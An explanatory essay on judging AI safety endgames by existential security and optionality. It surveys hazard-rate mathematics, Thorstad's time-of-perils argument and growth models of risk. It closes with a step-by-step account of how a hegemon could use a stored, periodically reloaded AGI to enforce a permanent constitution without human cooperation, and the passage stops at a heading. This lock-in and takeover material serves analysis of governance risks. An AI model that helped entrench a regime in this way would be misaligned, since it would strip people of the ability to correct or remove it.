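# Existential security and optionality as criteria for judging an AI safety endgame

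## What an AI safety endgame is and how one can be judged

An AI safety endgame is the lasting arrangement of the world that a strategy for advanced AI aims to bring about. The strategy consists of the steps toward it, such as research into how AI systems acquire their goals, rules for the companies that train them, and treaties between governments. A full description of an endgame would cover who controls the most capable systems, what prevents anyone else from building a dangerous one, and how much of the arrangement later generations could still change.

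Two criteria for judging an AI safety endgame are existential security and optionality. An endgame provides existential security if the risk of losing humanity's future becomes very low and stays very low for centuries. It preserves optionality if people can still change course afterwards. An arrangement can do well on one criterion and badly on the other. For example, a world of many independent states, each with weapons that could end civilisation, keeps many options open but is unsafe. A world order that guards against every such weapon by freezing its own institutions may be safe for a very long time but leave its citizens little to decide.

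These strategies are concerned with superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in all domains. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think that AI smarter than the smartest humans may arrive in the 2020s or 2030s. Some philosophers doubt that the idea is coherent. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, reports the objection that intelligence is a bundle of separate capacities with no common scale, so "more intelligent than any human" may have no definite meaning. It also gives Nick Bostrom's reply that a mind with ordinary human thoughts that ran a trillion times faster would be superintelligent in a clear sense. The danger may not depend on the answer, since millions of AI systems at roughly human level could also threaten humanity if they controlled weapons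 and large parts of the economy.

An AI system is aligned when it has the goals its developers intended. Barnett and Scher describe alignment research as learning to understand AI systems well enough to shape their goals, and they think it may take decades. This definition of alignment doesn't specify whose intentions count, so a system aligned with one government's wishes could serve that government against everyone else.

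### Endgame safety and survival stories

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes uses "endgame" to mean a short, hurried period, whereas the endgame used for judging strategies is the lasting order of things that follows it. In *“Endgame safety” for AGI*, he coined the label "endgame safety" for research that nobody did, or could do, in advance, and that is left until the last moments before (or even after) people are running AGI capable of escaping their control. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities. Byrnes's plainest example is checking each line of the finished source code for bugs, which has to wait until the code exists. He expects researchers to be desperately short of time at that point, because if they hold back, someone less careful will probably go ahead.

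The survival stories of Cappelen and colleagues come closer. They set out four ways in which humanity might live through the development of powerful AI:

- scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful;
- humanity bans the research that would make it so;
- extremely powerful systems emerge, and their goals keep them from destroying humanity;
- people reliably detect and disable any system that has destructive goals.

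The three philosophers treat the four stories as layers of protection, any one of which is enough. Each story identifies what prevented the destruction, but most describe little of the resulting world. The third could be true whether one government or a hundred command the aligned systems. The ban comes closest to describing an endgame, because the philosophers require it to be an equilibrium, an arrangement that can hold for thousands of years.

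Their standard of survival is also more lenient than the two criteria. They look a few thousand years ahead and count three outcomes as failure: extinction, a drastic fall in population over thousands of years, and a loss of autonomy so deep that people can no longer make meaningful choices. They do not count it as failure if AI systems hold political power over humans who remain fairly free in their private lives. Whether such a world would be an acceptable endgame depends mainly on whether people could ever take the power back and what they would lose if they could not, which their definition does not consider.

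### When a future counts as lost

An endgame must avoid what is usually called an existential catastrophe. *The Precipice* (Ord, 2020), a book by an Oxford philosopher, describes this as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and existential risks as risks that threaten such destruction. The catastrophe could be extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, or an inescapable dystopia. A new dark age that ended after some centuries would not qualify, however terrible.

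In a Future of Life Institute podcast interview about his book *The Precipice* (2020), Ord explained humanity's potential as the set of futures it could still bring about. Extinction shrinks the set to one, since nobody is left to choose. An unrecoverable collapse leaves only a few poor futures. In an unrecoverable dystopia, economic or political systems confine humanity to a bad subset of the futures it once had. Ord uses "humanity" broadly, so digital beings who replaced us would count as its heirs if they could realise one of the best futures open to us, but not if their existence had little value. An endgame in which humans eventually hand over to something else is therefore not necessarily a failure.

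Because existential catastrophe includes dystopia, an AI safety endgame can fail even if everyone survives. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves 2023), a survey of possible definitions, gives an example in which a totalitarian regime takes over the world and uses powerful AI to make its rule permanent. Only the inner circle knows that the rule is permanent. A resistance movement forms, and people may rationally hope for its success, on the evidence they have, for as long as humanity lasts. On Greaves's preferred account, the catastrophe occurs at the takeover, and no second catastrophe occurs if the public later learns the truth.

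Greaves also shows that the meaning of "potential" matters. The simplest reading is the value of the best future that remains possible. On that reading hardly anything destroys potential, because hardly anything becomes strictly impossible; even after extinction, a freak quantum fluctuation could in principle restore humanity atom by atom. Greaves illustrates a more practical difficulty with a case called "Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch", in which a global dictatorship is very likely to last until humanity dies out, but there is about a 1% chance that someone overthrows it. The best possible future is as good as it was before the takeover, so this reading counts no loss of potential, even though nearly all the probability of reaching that future is gone.

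Her solution is to measure expected value, the value of each possible future weighted by its probability. Roughly, an event C is an existential catastrophe when

E − E(C) > α × (E − E(X)).

Here E is the expected value of the future as things stand, E(C) is its expected value if C happened, and E(X) is its expected value if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. The factor α is some large fraction, and Greaves thinks 90% and 50% are both reasonable. Suppose a free future is worth 100, dictatorship and extinction are both worth 0, and the chance of a free future is 80% before the takeover and 1% after it. Expected value then drops from 80 to 1, a loss of 79 out of a possible 80. This loss of about 99% exceeds both thresholds, even though the best possible future is still worth 100.

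In the Future of Life Institute interview, Ord describes potential as the value of the best worlds "realistically realizable" by us, which excludes quantum miracles. But Greaves argues that this kind of distinction between realistic and bare possibilities has to depend on how probable each is, and that leads back to expected value. She concludes that the two ways of defining existential catastrophe come to the same thing once "potential" is properly defined.

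The expected-value reading is the safer one for judging endgames, because under it a proposal earns no credit for an exit that exists only on paper, such as a treaty amendment clause that no signatory could invoke. This reading also has a gap, which Greaves illustrates with an admittedly unrealistic case. A sadist creates an astronomical number of tormented people this century, after which everything returns to normal. The expected value lost could match that of extinction, even though the future from then on is intact. Greaves suggests excluding such cases by adding a condition of permanence, which Ord already intends.

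### Three phases and two criteria

Both criteria come from Ord's three-phase plan for humanity, which is not specific to AI. Aird's *What is existential security*, a commentary built around long quotations from Ord's book, lists the phases as reaching existential security, the long reflection, and achieving our potential.

Existential security is "a place where existential risk is low and stays low". To reach it, humanity has to preserve its potential by getting out of immediate danger, and protect that potential with safeguards that last. Aird quotes Ord, who compares the first task to fighting the latest fire and the second to making changes so that fire never again poses a serious threat. The risk need not reach zero, which Ord regards as an impossible target. The first criterion for judging an AI safety endgame is taken almost word for word from this first phase, reaching existential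 security.

The second phase, the long reflection, is a proposed long, safe period in which humanity works out what is valuable before making irreversible choices. The criterion of optionality comes from this phase, though less directly. Reflection is useful only if people can act on its results. Later generations could not do so if an earlier one had already fixed the values of every powerful institution, or handed all decisions to a machine that nobody can correct. The second phase therefore requires that a wide range of futures remain open and that people keep the means to choose among them.

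The third phase, achieving our potential, yields no criterion for an endgame, because the reflection in the second phase is supposed to find out what achieving it would involve. People who are already sure what the best future looks like will see less point in that reflection, and will care about optionality mainly in case they are wrong.

### Why surviving the arrival of superintelligence is not enough

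Much discussion of AI safety concerns whether humanity will survive the moment when someone first builds a superintelligence. Even if it does, and the first developer's system is aligned and does as it is told, dangers would remain. Less skilled or less cautious developers may be a few months behind. Terrorists may acquire weapons that AI helped to design, and Barnett and Scher expect that some of these, especially biological weapons, will be much easier to use than to defend against. Rival states may go to war over the first developer's lead. Or that developer may use its lead to dominate everyone else, which could produce what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world with one decision-making agency at the highest level that can prevent threats to its own supremacy. A singleton could be a benevolent world government or a permanent tyranny.

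Barnett and Scher consider a strategy they think reckless, in which the United States races to superintelligence and uses it to gain a decisive advantage over all other countries. They ask how the world would then reach a state with no significant year-on-year risk of human extinction, how it would avoid lock-in or authoritarianism, and how people would find out what is morally good. Winning the race would not settle any of these questions, and the first is hard enough that they class it among those still too vague to make a research project. They think the winner's ultimate goal should be to stabilise the global order and make careful reflection possible. This closely follows the first two phases of Ord's plan, but it is not independent support for the plan, because they take the idea of a long reflection from the same circle of writers.

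Their question about extinction is narrower than existential security. A stable global tyranny could pass it, which is presumably why they ask about authoritarianism separately. Elsewhere they describe a "victory state" for humanity, in which the ongoing existential risk from advanced AI is low. This is also narrower than existential security, because a world could reach the victory state and still lose its future to an engineered pandemic.

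The proposed answers to the question of what comes next fall into four broad kinds:

- In a verified halt, governments agree to stop the development of dangerous AI everywhere and inspect one another's computing facilities to make sure that it has stopped.
- Under one controlling power, a single state or project turns its lead in AI into lasting control over everyone else's AI development.
- In a joint international project, states build advanced AI together in one shared institution, for which CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, is the usual model.
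- With many powers in balance, several states or companies have advanced AI, and defensive technology or the threat of retaliation and sabotage keeps any of them from dominating the rest.

The same arrangement can be an endgame in one strategy and a step in another. The ban that Cappelen and colleagues describe has to protect humanity for thousands of years, so it has to work as an endgame. Barnett and Scher favour a halt that might last decades, until researchers know how to build powerful AI without catastrophe. One drawback they list is that the halt is "not a complete strategy". They mention a joint project as one way development might resume, but largely leave the choice for later.

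## How low existential risk must fall, and for how long

Judging an endgame by existential security requires knowing how low existential risk must fall and how long it must stay there. The two depend on each other, because even a tiny risk per century can make catastrophe almost certain over many centuries.

### Survival as a product

Divide the future into periods such as centuries, and let r_t stand for the hazard rate in period t, meaning the chance of an existential catastrophe in that period if none has happened before. Humanity gets through period t with probability 1 − r_t. To survive n periods it has to get through every one of them in turn, so its chance of doing so is

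S(n) = (1 − r_1) × (1 − r_2) × … × (1 − r_n).

If existential risk is a constant r per century, the chance of surviving n centuries is (1 − r)^n. For any r above zero, this shrinks toward zero as n grows, so reducing the risk to a smaller constant postpones catastrophe but doesn't prevent it. At 1% per century, the chance of surviving 100 centuries is about 37%, and the chance of surviving 1,000 centuries is about 1 in 23,000.

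A falling hazard rate may still fall too slowly for humanity to survive. Provided that no single period is certain to be fatal, humanity has a positive chance of surviving for ever if and only if the risks r_1, r_2, r_3, … add up to a finite total. Because 1 − r is never larger than e^(−r), S(n) is at most e^(−(r_1 + … + r_n)), which goes to zero if the sum grows without limit. If the total is finite, the risks from some period onward add up to less than one half. The chance of a catastrophe in any of those periods cannot exceed that sum, so if humanity reaches that period, it has a better than even chance of surviving for ever.

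Suppose existential risk starts at 1% per century and runs 1/100, 1/101, 1/102 and so on. The risk approaches zero, but the sum of the risks is infinite. The chance of surviving n centuries is 99/(99 + n), which is one half after 99 centuries and approaches zero as n grows. If the risk also starts at 1% but runs 1/100, 1/121, 1/144 and so on (one over the squares of 10, 11, 12 and so on), the sum is finite and the chance of surviving forever is exactly 90%.

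Ord works through two cases in *The Precipice*. If humanity reduced existential risk to 1% per century and held it there, it would last another 100 centuries on average, which he points out is only 5% of the time it has already survived. If it instead cut the risk by a tenth each century after reaching 1% (1%, 0.9%, 0.81% and so on), the risks would add up to 10%, and the chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe would be about 90.46%. Ord compares this to a budget in which humanity has a fixed amount of risk for its whole future, and each generation that takes a large share leaves less for the rest.

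Aird adds that a constant risk can be acceptable if the future is finite. If some physical limit, such as the death of the last stars, ends everything in a trillion years, a constant risk of 1 in 100 trillion per year adds up to only about 1% by then. But nobody could show that a human institution was anywhere near that safe. Aird's other qualification, that the risk doesn't have to fall in every period as long as the trend is downward, is more useful in practice.

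### A threshold for centuries rather than for ever

*Existential security*, a wiki entry from the effective altruism community, defines the term as "a stable state of negligible existential risk" but gives no number. One workable reading is a total risk below 1% over ten centuries, though both figures are choices. Ten centuries is long enough to outlast an arrangement's founders and everyone who knew them, but short enough that one can still reason about institutions. If the risk per century, r, is constant, then 1 − (1 − r)^10 must be below 1%, which limits r to about 0.1% per century, or 1 in 100,000 per year.

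An arrangement can meet this threshold and fail Ord's standard, or the reverse:

| Hazard rate per century | Total risk over ten centuries | Chance of surviving for ever |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, constant | 9.6% | 0 |
| 1%, falling by a tenth each century | 6.3% | 90.5% |
| 0.1%, constant | 1.0% | 0 |
| 0.1%, falling by a tenth each century | 0.6% | 99.0% |

Ord's falling case is too dangerous at the start to meet the ten-century threshold. A constant risk of 0.1% per century meets it, although it makes catastrophe certain in the end. Humanity would still last 100,000 years on average, which would give later generations plenty of time to reduce the risk further, provided they were able to. An arrangement that held the risk at 0.1% but prevented anyone from lowering it would only postpone the catastrophe.

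The threshold is far below most published estimates of present risk. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, more than 150 times the threshold.

### Natural extinction as a yardstick

One comparison is the risk from asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural hazards, which humanity has faced for its whole history. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) use the length of that history to put an upper limit on the natural extinction rate. They assume a constant yearly rate μ, which gives a species a probability of e^(−μt) of lasting t years. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the natural rate were 1 in 14,000 per year, the chance of lasting that long would be about one in a million, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000 per year, the chance would be one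 in ten, so the true rate is probably below that too. If the record begins with the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, the same one-in-ten standard gives a limit of 1 in 870,000 per year.

Only a species that has survived for a long time can study its own past, so a long record might reflect luck. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues answer that a lucky species in a very dangerous world would usually have developed science early, and so would see only a short record. If the ability to do science arises in a single chance step that is equally likely at any time, correcting for this bias changes the limits by less than a factor of two. The bias can be larger if the step becomes more likely over time or if several steps are needed. The limits no longer hold if the ability takes a fixed period of nearly 200,000 years to develop, with no role for chance, but Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find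 this implausible.

The threshold of 1 in 100,000 per year is therefore close to the limit that the record of *Homo sapiens* supports. These are upper limits, though, and the actual natural risk may be much lower. Ord estimates it at about 1 in 10,000 per century, or 1 in a million per year. If he is right, natural hazards account for a tenth of the risk the threshold allows, and all human-made dangers, including AI, must together stay within the other nine tenths. The long record is not evidence that human-made risks are low, because our ancestors did not face them. It also covers only extinction, so it is no evidence about the chance of a permanent dystopia.

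### Doubt about the endgame itself

The calculations so far assume a known hazard rate. Nobody knows what the rate would be under a proposed endgame, and this uncertainty can matter more than the risk the designers expect.

Suppose some governments agree on an arrangement, and have 90% credence that it will hold the risk to 0.1% per century. The other 10% covers everything they may have got wrong. Perhaps inspectors can't find a certain type of computing facility, or the AI systems that guard the arrangement are less well aligned than they seem. In that case the risk is 10% per century. A sound arrangement has a ten-century risk of about 1.0%, whereas a flawed one has a ten-century risk of 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65.1%. The overall risk is

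0.9 × 1.0% + 0.1 × 65.1% ≈ 7.4%.

About 6.5 of the 7.4 percentage points of risk come from the possibility that the arrangement is flawed. Making the sound version safer hardly helps, since the total would still be 6.5% if that version were risk-free. Halving the credence in a flaw would lower the total to 4.2%. To bring it under 1%, the governments' credence in a flaw would have to be below about 1.5%, even if a sound arrangement carried no risk. The numbers are illustrative, but a risk of 10% per century is not an extreme assumption for a flawed arrangement, since Ord's estimate for the present century is higher.

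Survival alone would reduce the doubt very slowly. After a century without catastrophe, credence in the flaw should fall from 10% to 9.1%, and after ten centuries to 3.8%. By the one-in-ten standard that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use for natural risk, an arrangement would need about 230,000 years without a catastrophe to make hazard rates above 1 in 100,000 per year unlikely.

Smaller failures are more informative because they are more frequent. Suppose one in a hundred serious breaches of the arrangement leads to catastrophe. A flawed arrangement would then have roughly ten breaches per century, and a sound one about one every thousand years. A decade without a breach would lower credence that the arrangement is flawed from 10% to about 4%, nearly as much as ten centuries of survival would. This works only if people have some idea of how often breaches lead to catastrophe and would notice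 a breach, since inspectors who missed a secret AI project would wrongly record a decade without one.

A second safeguard or a later repair can also reduce the risk from a flaw. If the second safeguard would suffice on its own, and each safeguard has an independent 10% chance of being flawed, both are flawed in only 1% of cases, and the ten-century total falls to about 1.6%. Real safeguards are rarely this independent, since the same people may have designed both on the same mistaken assumption. If later generations instead always found and repaired the flaw after one century, the total would be about 2.0% rather than 7.4%. The ability to change an arrangement can therefore make it safer, provided that people use it to fix mistakes and not to abandon safeguards that work.

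### What one safe century is worth

The value of reducing existential risk now also depends on whether safety will last. Many people who work on existential risk believe both that it is very high this century and that reducing it has astronomical value. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the first belief undermines the second unless the risk will soon fall.

In his simplest model, every century of human existence has the same value v, the hazard rate is r in every century, and every catastrophe is an extinction, so nothing of value follows it. The expected value of the future is then

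v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

If existential risk is 20% per century, the future is worth only four times as much as one century, but at 0.1% it is worth 999 times as much.

Now suppose that some action removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves all later risk unchanged. It raises the chance of surviving this century by fr. Survival is worth v for the century itself plus v(1 − r)/r for the expected future after it, which together make v/r. The gain is therefore

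fr × v/r = fv.

The gain from cutting this century's risk by a given fraction does not depend on the hazard rate. When the risk is high, there is more of it to remove, but the future being protected is proportionally shorter. Halving this century's risk from 20% to 10% is worth half of v, the value of one century, and so is halving it from 2% to 1%. Even removing it entirely gains no more than v.

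The gain is larger if later centuries are worth more than the present one, as they might be if humanity grows in numbers or welfare. Thorstad tries a model in which value grows with the square of time, which makes a long future more valuable but no more likely. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth 4.5v at a hazard rate of 20%, but 49,950v at 0.2%.

A permanent reduction in risk is worth far more. In the simple model, lowering the hazard rate from 20% to 0.1% in every century raises the value of the future from 4v to 999v, a gain of 995v, whereas making a single century perfectly safe adds only v. Longtermism, the view that the most important effects of our actions are those on the far future, therefore requires risk to stay low after the present danger has passed. If the risk stays high, humanity will probably lose the future anyway.

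### The time of perils

The usual reply to Thorstad is that the risk will not stay high. According to the "time of perils" hypothesis, which he traces to the astronomer Carl Sagan, humanity has acquired the means to destroy itself but not yet the ability to manage them, and will be much safer if it survives this period. Thorstad accepts that this could restore the astronomical value of reducing risk. If the perils last N centuries and V_SAFE is the value of the future once they are over, the gain from removing a fraction f of this century's risk is

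fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1) × V_SAFE.

The left-hand term is the benefit during the perils and is always less than v, so nearly all of any large gain comes from the right-hand term, the better chance of reaching the safe period. The table gives Thorstad's values for removing a tenth of this century's risk, assuming a 20% risk per century during the perils.

| Risk per century after the perils | 2 centuries of peril | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
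|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3.0v |

Spending heavily to get through a period of high existential risk makes sense only if the period is short and the later risk is very low. Someone who faces a 20% daily chance of death for one weekend, with a long life to follow, has good reason to spend a lot on surviving it, but if the same daily risk lasted a year, they would almost certainly die whatever they spent.

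Thorstad thinks the evidence for a short time of perils is weak. A defender can answer that the case doesn't require confidence in the hypothesis. A 10% credence that the perils will last two centuries and give way to a risk of 0.01% alone adds 16v to the expected gain. This is a fair reply to anyone who would act on small chances of a very large benefit, but it makes the whole case depend on a credence that is hard to justify.

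Another reply is that the case for reducing risk doesn't depend on the far future. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, finds that in most of the scenarios he models, spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce AI risk is justified even if future generations are given no weight. This supports work on AI safety whichever endgame follows, but it gives no reason to prefer an endgame that is safe for ten centuries to one that is safe for fifty years.

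Thorstad also sets aside the possibility that matters most for AI strategy, which is that advanced AI might end the time of perils, for instance by putting civilisation under one entity that could manage every existential risk. He mentions this in a footnote and says the question is too large for his paper. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he argues that leading arguments fail to show that AI systems would seek power to a catastrophic degree. Someone who agrees with that has less reason to think the present is so perilous and, by Thorstad's own model, should value a one-off reduction in risk more highly per percentage point.

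### Safeguards that accumulate and dangers that run out

One of the two reasons Ord gives why the hazard rate might keep falling, even if effort does not keep increasing, is that safeguards built in this century may still work in later ones. Research into existential risk, institutions that manage it and habits of prudence can all help people born long afterwards. If each century's work removed a tenth of the remaining risk and none of the earlier work was lost, the result would be Ord's falling case. But if old safeguards decayed as fast as people built new ones, the risk would level off and catastrophe would again be certain eventually.

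Thorstad doubts that such improvements would be large enough, and gives greater unity among nations as an example. A country with 5% of the world's population has reason to count only its own people when it decides how much to spend on safety. If it united with every other country, it would count twenty times as many people, so he reasons that unity could make reducing existential risk at most twenty times as important to it. But cutting the risk from 20% per century to 0.1% means reducing it by a factor of two hundred. The comparison is loose, because the risk need not fall in proportion to how much governments care about it. A treaty that ended an arms race, for example, could remove most of a danger at once. Still, he is right that general hopes about wisdom and cooperation are not an estimate, and that a proposal has to identify which danger its institutions would reduce and by how much.

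The other reason is that there may be a limited number of dangerous technologies to discover. Once humanity had invented them all and learned to handle them, new inventions would add no further risk, but the total risk along the way could still be very large. If fifty dangerous inventions lie ahead and each has a 5% chance of ending civilisation, humanity has less than an 8% chance of surviving them all, however long it takes. And an invention can remain dangerous after people have learned to handle it, since the knowledge of how to make a weapon doesn't disappear.

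Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, gives reasons to think that bad surprises remain, in particular "recipes for ruin", which are simple and cheap procedures that an ordinary person or small group could use to do catastrophic damage. Nobody knows of one today, but an atomic bomb would once have seemed absurd, since it destroys a city by bringing together two inert pieces of material, each small enough for one person to carry. Nielsen expects that someone will eventually discover recipes for ruin if research continues under present institutions, and that superintelligence would speed up the discovery. Whether a recipe is ruinous also depends on what people have already built, such as a defence against it. Bostrom's similar "vulnerable world hypothesis" is that some level of technology would almost certainly bring devastation under present institutions.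 An endgame that relies on new dangers running out therefore needs a way to survive the worst of them first.

Some people propose space settlement as a third way out, because no single disaster would reach every planet. Thorstad replies that settlement protects mainly against natural hazards, which are a tiny share of the risk on Ord's estimates. A hostile superintelligence that controlled the Earth would be unlikely to leave a colony on Mars alone. The distances between stars might give real protection, but only after many millennia. *Space settlement and the time of perils* (Rendall, 2024) disputes Thorstad's conclusion. For AI risk, though, settlement would come too late to replace an arrangement on Earth.

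### Whether richer societies will buy enough safety

The most developed argument for a falling hazard rate comes from economics. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that as people grow richer, they will give up more consumption for safety, so existential risk first rises with technology and later falls. They call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar pattern that some economists expect for pollution.

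In their main model, technology A grows at a constant rate and sets the most that society can consume. A planner chooses what fraction x of this maximum to consume and gives up the rest for safety. The giving up can take the form of spending, such as systems that detect new diseases, or of a ban on a profitable but risky technology. The hazard rate is

δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β,

where δ̄ is a constant. The exponent α measures how strongly technology raises the risk, and β how strongly restraint lowers it. They assume that β is greater than α, which means that society can always reduce the risk while keeping its present level of consumption, if it devotes all further growth to safety.

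Early on, the planner gives up no consumption for safety, because consumption is scarce enough that more of it is worth the added danger. Later, extra consumption brings little benefit and people have more to lose, so the planner gives up more and more of it for safety. How quickly this happens depends on γ, the rate at which the benefit of extra consumption declines as people get richer. If γ is greater than 1, the hazard rate eventually falls by a fixed percentage each year, so the total risk is finite and humanity may survive for ever. If γ equals 1, the hazard rate falls only in proportion to 1/t, where t is time. This is too slow because the total risk is still infinite, as it was with the sequence 1/100, 1/101, 1/102. If γ is below 1, the hazard rate settles at a positive level.

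Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate the model with γ = 1.5, technology that grows 2% a year, and a present risk of about 0.1% per year. The risk peaks about 25 years from now, and the chance of surviving forever is about 65%. That is encouraging compared with certain doom, but far from existential security. Under their long-run formula, the annual risk eventually falls by only about 0.4% a year, so it would take more than a thousand years to fall from its peak to 1 in 100,000.

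More surprisingly, they conclude that faster growth can make survival more likely. If the risk at each moment depends on what technology exists, and society passes through each level of technology once, then moving faster means spending less time at each dangerous level. In their example, a sudden ten-year leap forward raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. Permanent stagnation keeps the hazard rate above zero forever, which makes eventual catastrophe certain. This counts against freezing all technology forever, but much less against halting dangerous AI for a few decades. Even a permanently frozen world could meet a ten-century threshold if its hazard rate were very low, though it would eventually suffer a catastrophe.

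The result changes if the danger comes from developing new technologies rather than from having them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this danger transition risk. Complete stagnation is then the safest course, and faster growth may raise or lower the total risk. Much of the danger from superintelligence seems to be transition risk, because a first system with the wrong goals could cause a catastrophe as soon as someone built it. In the December 2025 version of their paper, they put more weight on the fact that risky technologies already exist, and conclude that the growth rate with the least risk is typically positive and may easily be high.

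Faster growth can also raise total risk if safety work doesn't speed up with it. In one example, safety measures improve steadily with time, whatever happens to the rest of technology. The total risk is finite if technology advances slowly enough, but if technology speeds up past a certain point, the total becomes infinite and survival impossible. This example is more relevant than the main model if alignment research needs a certain number of years, however much money and computing power is available.

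Among other criticisms, Thorstad objects that an earlier version, which Aschenbrenner wrote alone, attributed risk to consumption, when the dangers that worry people most, such as engineered pandemics and misaligned AI, come from technology. The 2024 version largely meets this objection, because its hazard rate depends directly on technology. Thorstad also argues that safety research can be dangerous. A system that could deflect an asteroid away from the Earth could also deflect one toward it, and Ord thinks that humanity would be safer without such a system. This objection still applies, since the model assumes that enough restraint and spending will always reduce the risk. Aschenbrenner acknowledged that catastrophe may be unavoidable if risk grows strongly with the size of the economy and safety research yields rapidly diminishing returns.

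The assumption most open to doubt is that one planner chooses the best policy for everyone. In reality, a country that pays for safety bears the whole cost but shares the benefit with the rest of the world, so each country has reason to leave the expense to others. Carl Shulman, commenting on Aschenbrenner's draft in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, adds that states may spend on war and dangerous technology because they fear that a rival will conquer them, and that greater wealth doesn't remove this fear. Similarly, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that giving more resources to each company competing to build AGI always brings AGI sooner, but can make a catastrophe more or less likely, depending on which side of a cutoff the companies are on.

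Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that poor policy could weaken or reverse their result. Growing wealth makes safety easier to afford, which might be enough to bring the risk down under a world authority or a binding agreement. But rivals who each fear falling behind could spend the same wealth on racing faster.

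## How safeguards and mistakes come to last for centuries

A world authority or a binding agreement can keep existential risk low for centuries only if it lasts that long, and few political arrangements have. Advanced AI could make lasting arrangements much easier to build. But the methods that preserve an arrangement work whatever its content. If a government can stop all its successors from undoing a ban on engineered pathogens, it can preserve an unjust distribution of power in the same way, and any mistakes overlooked by the people who wrote the ban would last as well.

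### What has ended past regimes

Many regimes have ended because a leader died. Francisco Franco ruled Spain until his death in 1975, and three years later Spain had a democratic constitution. Even when a loyal successor takes over, values drift, because parents and governments cannot determine exactly what the next generation will believe.

Other regimes fell when the people who enforced their orders stopped obeying. *The importance of AI character* (MacAskill and Davidson, 2026) describes the attempted coup in Moscow in 1991, when the plotters ordered a special forces unit to storm the building where Boris Yeltsin and the democratic opposition were sheltering. The unit's commanders refused, and the coup collapsed. Foreign armies have ended some of the most brutal regimes. The Khmer Rouge abolished religion in Cambodia and purged their own party, but held power for less than four years before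 Vietnam invaded. Droughts, floods and epidemics have also upset established political orders.

The philosopher William MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that advanced AI could weaken or remove all these causes of change. He is answering people who conclude from history's constant flux that, short of extinction, almost nothing done today will make a predictable difference in the very long run. He replies that a roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins, but always settles in one slot. The comparison shows only that flux can end. He thinks it might end soon because technology could lift the limits on people who want to control the future. Until now, such people have died, been unable to choose their successors' values, and had no institution that would reliably pursue their goals after them.

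### When something counts as locked in

Lock-in is a state in which some value, institution or distribution of power is so stable that it is very unlikely to change for a very long time. *What is lock-in?*, a survey of the term, includes a narrower definition from the physicist Jess Riedel, under which values are locked in if an AGI singleton holds them and they don't change over time. This definition excludes a stalemate among several powers, which could last just as long.

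*AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, defines a feature of the world as locked in at a particular time if there is notable uncertainty about its long-run form before that time and much less afterwards. Far fewer possibilities then have a non-trivial probability. MacAskill considers this the best definition he knows, though he points out that "notable" and "much less" don't set a precise threshold.

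The definition usefully covers cases in which people could change course but won't. If a dictator could repeal a law tomorrow but will never want to, the law is as secure as one that a machine enforces against everybody. The probability of change is what matters, as with Greaves's dictatorship that has a 1% chance of overthrow. The definition also covers a society that keeps changing within narrow limits, such as an endless cycle of boom and bust.

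### An AI-enforced constitution, step by step

*AGI and Lock-in* contains the main argument that values could persist indefinitely. In MacAskill's restatement, the argument begins with a hegemon, meaning a country, company, alliance or world government that dominates everyone else militarily. The hegemon wants to make some constitution permanent, and the constitution can be as complex as it likes. It would take four steps:

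1. It trains an AGI that understands the constitution and has the goal of enforcing it.
2. It gives the AGI the power to do so. The AGI might run the country itself. Alternatively, every military and police robot might obey the constitution, consult the AGI in doubtful cases, and stop anyone from building robots that are not loyal to it.
3. It stores copies of the AGI's weights, the numbers that determine how a neural network behaves, in several places.
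4. It reloads the original AGI from time to time to check that the versions in service still have their original goals, which could shift as they learn.

Religions and states have survived for centuries partly because people could copy their scriptures and constitutions unchanged, but each generation has read those texts in its own way. Storing an AGI would preserve an interpreter along with the text. MacAskill compares consulting it to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask them what the US Constitution means, instead of leaving its interpretation to the Supreme Court.

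Digital copying can be almost perfectly reliable. Suppose the hegemon keeps five copies, compares them once a year, and replaces any that differ from the majority. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of becoming corrupted each year, the chance that three or more are corrupted in the same year is about 1 in 100,000. Over a thousand years this adds up to about 1%. With eleven copies, the chance of failure over a thousand years falls below one in two million. The calculation assumes that copies fail independently, but a saboteur with access to every site could corrupt them all at once.

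These checks detect departures from the original, so they can't correct an error in the original itself. If the constitution's drafters forgot to protect some group, or trained the AGI on a slightly wrong reading of a clause, each check would restore that error along with everything else. Better copying therefore makes flaws last longer along with the safeguards.

Enforcing rules without human cooperation would be a bigger break with the past than reliable copying. Today even a dictator needs officers, officials and police, who may desert him. He would not need them if AI systems that never disobeyed could run his army and administration. He could also use surveillance and automated lie detection to find dissenters before they organised. The same tools might catch a terrorist preparing a biological weapon, so a government could have good reasons to install them long before anyone used them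 to make a regime permanent.

### Where the argument could fail

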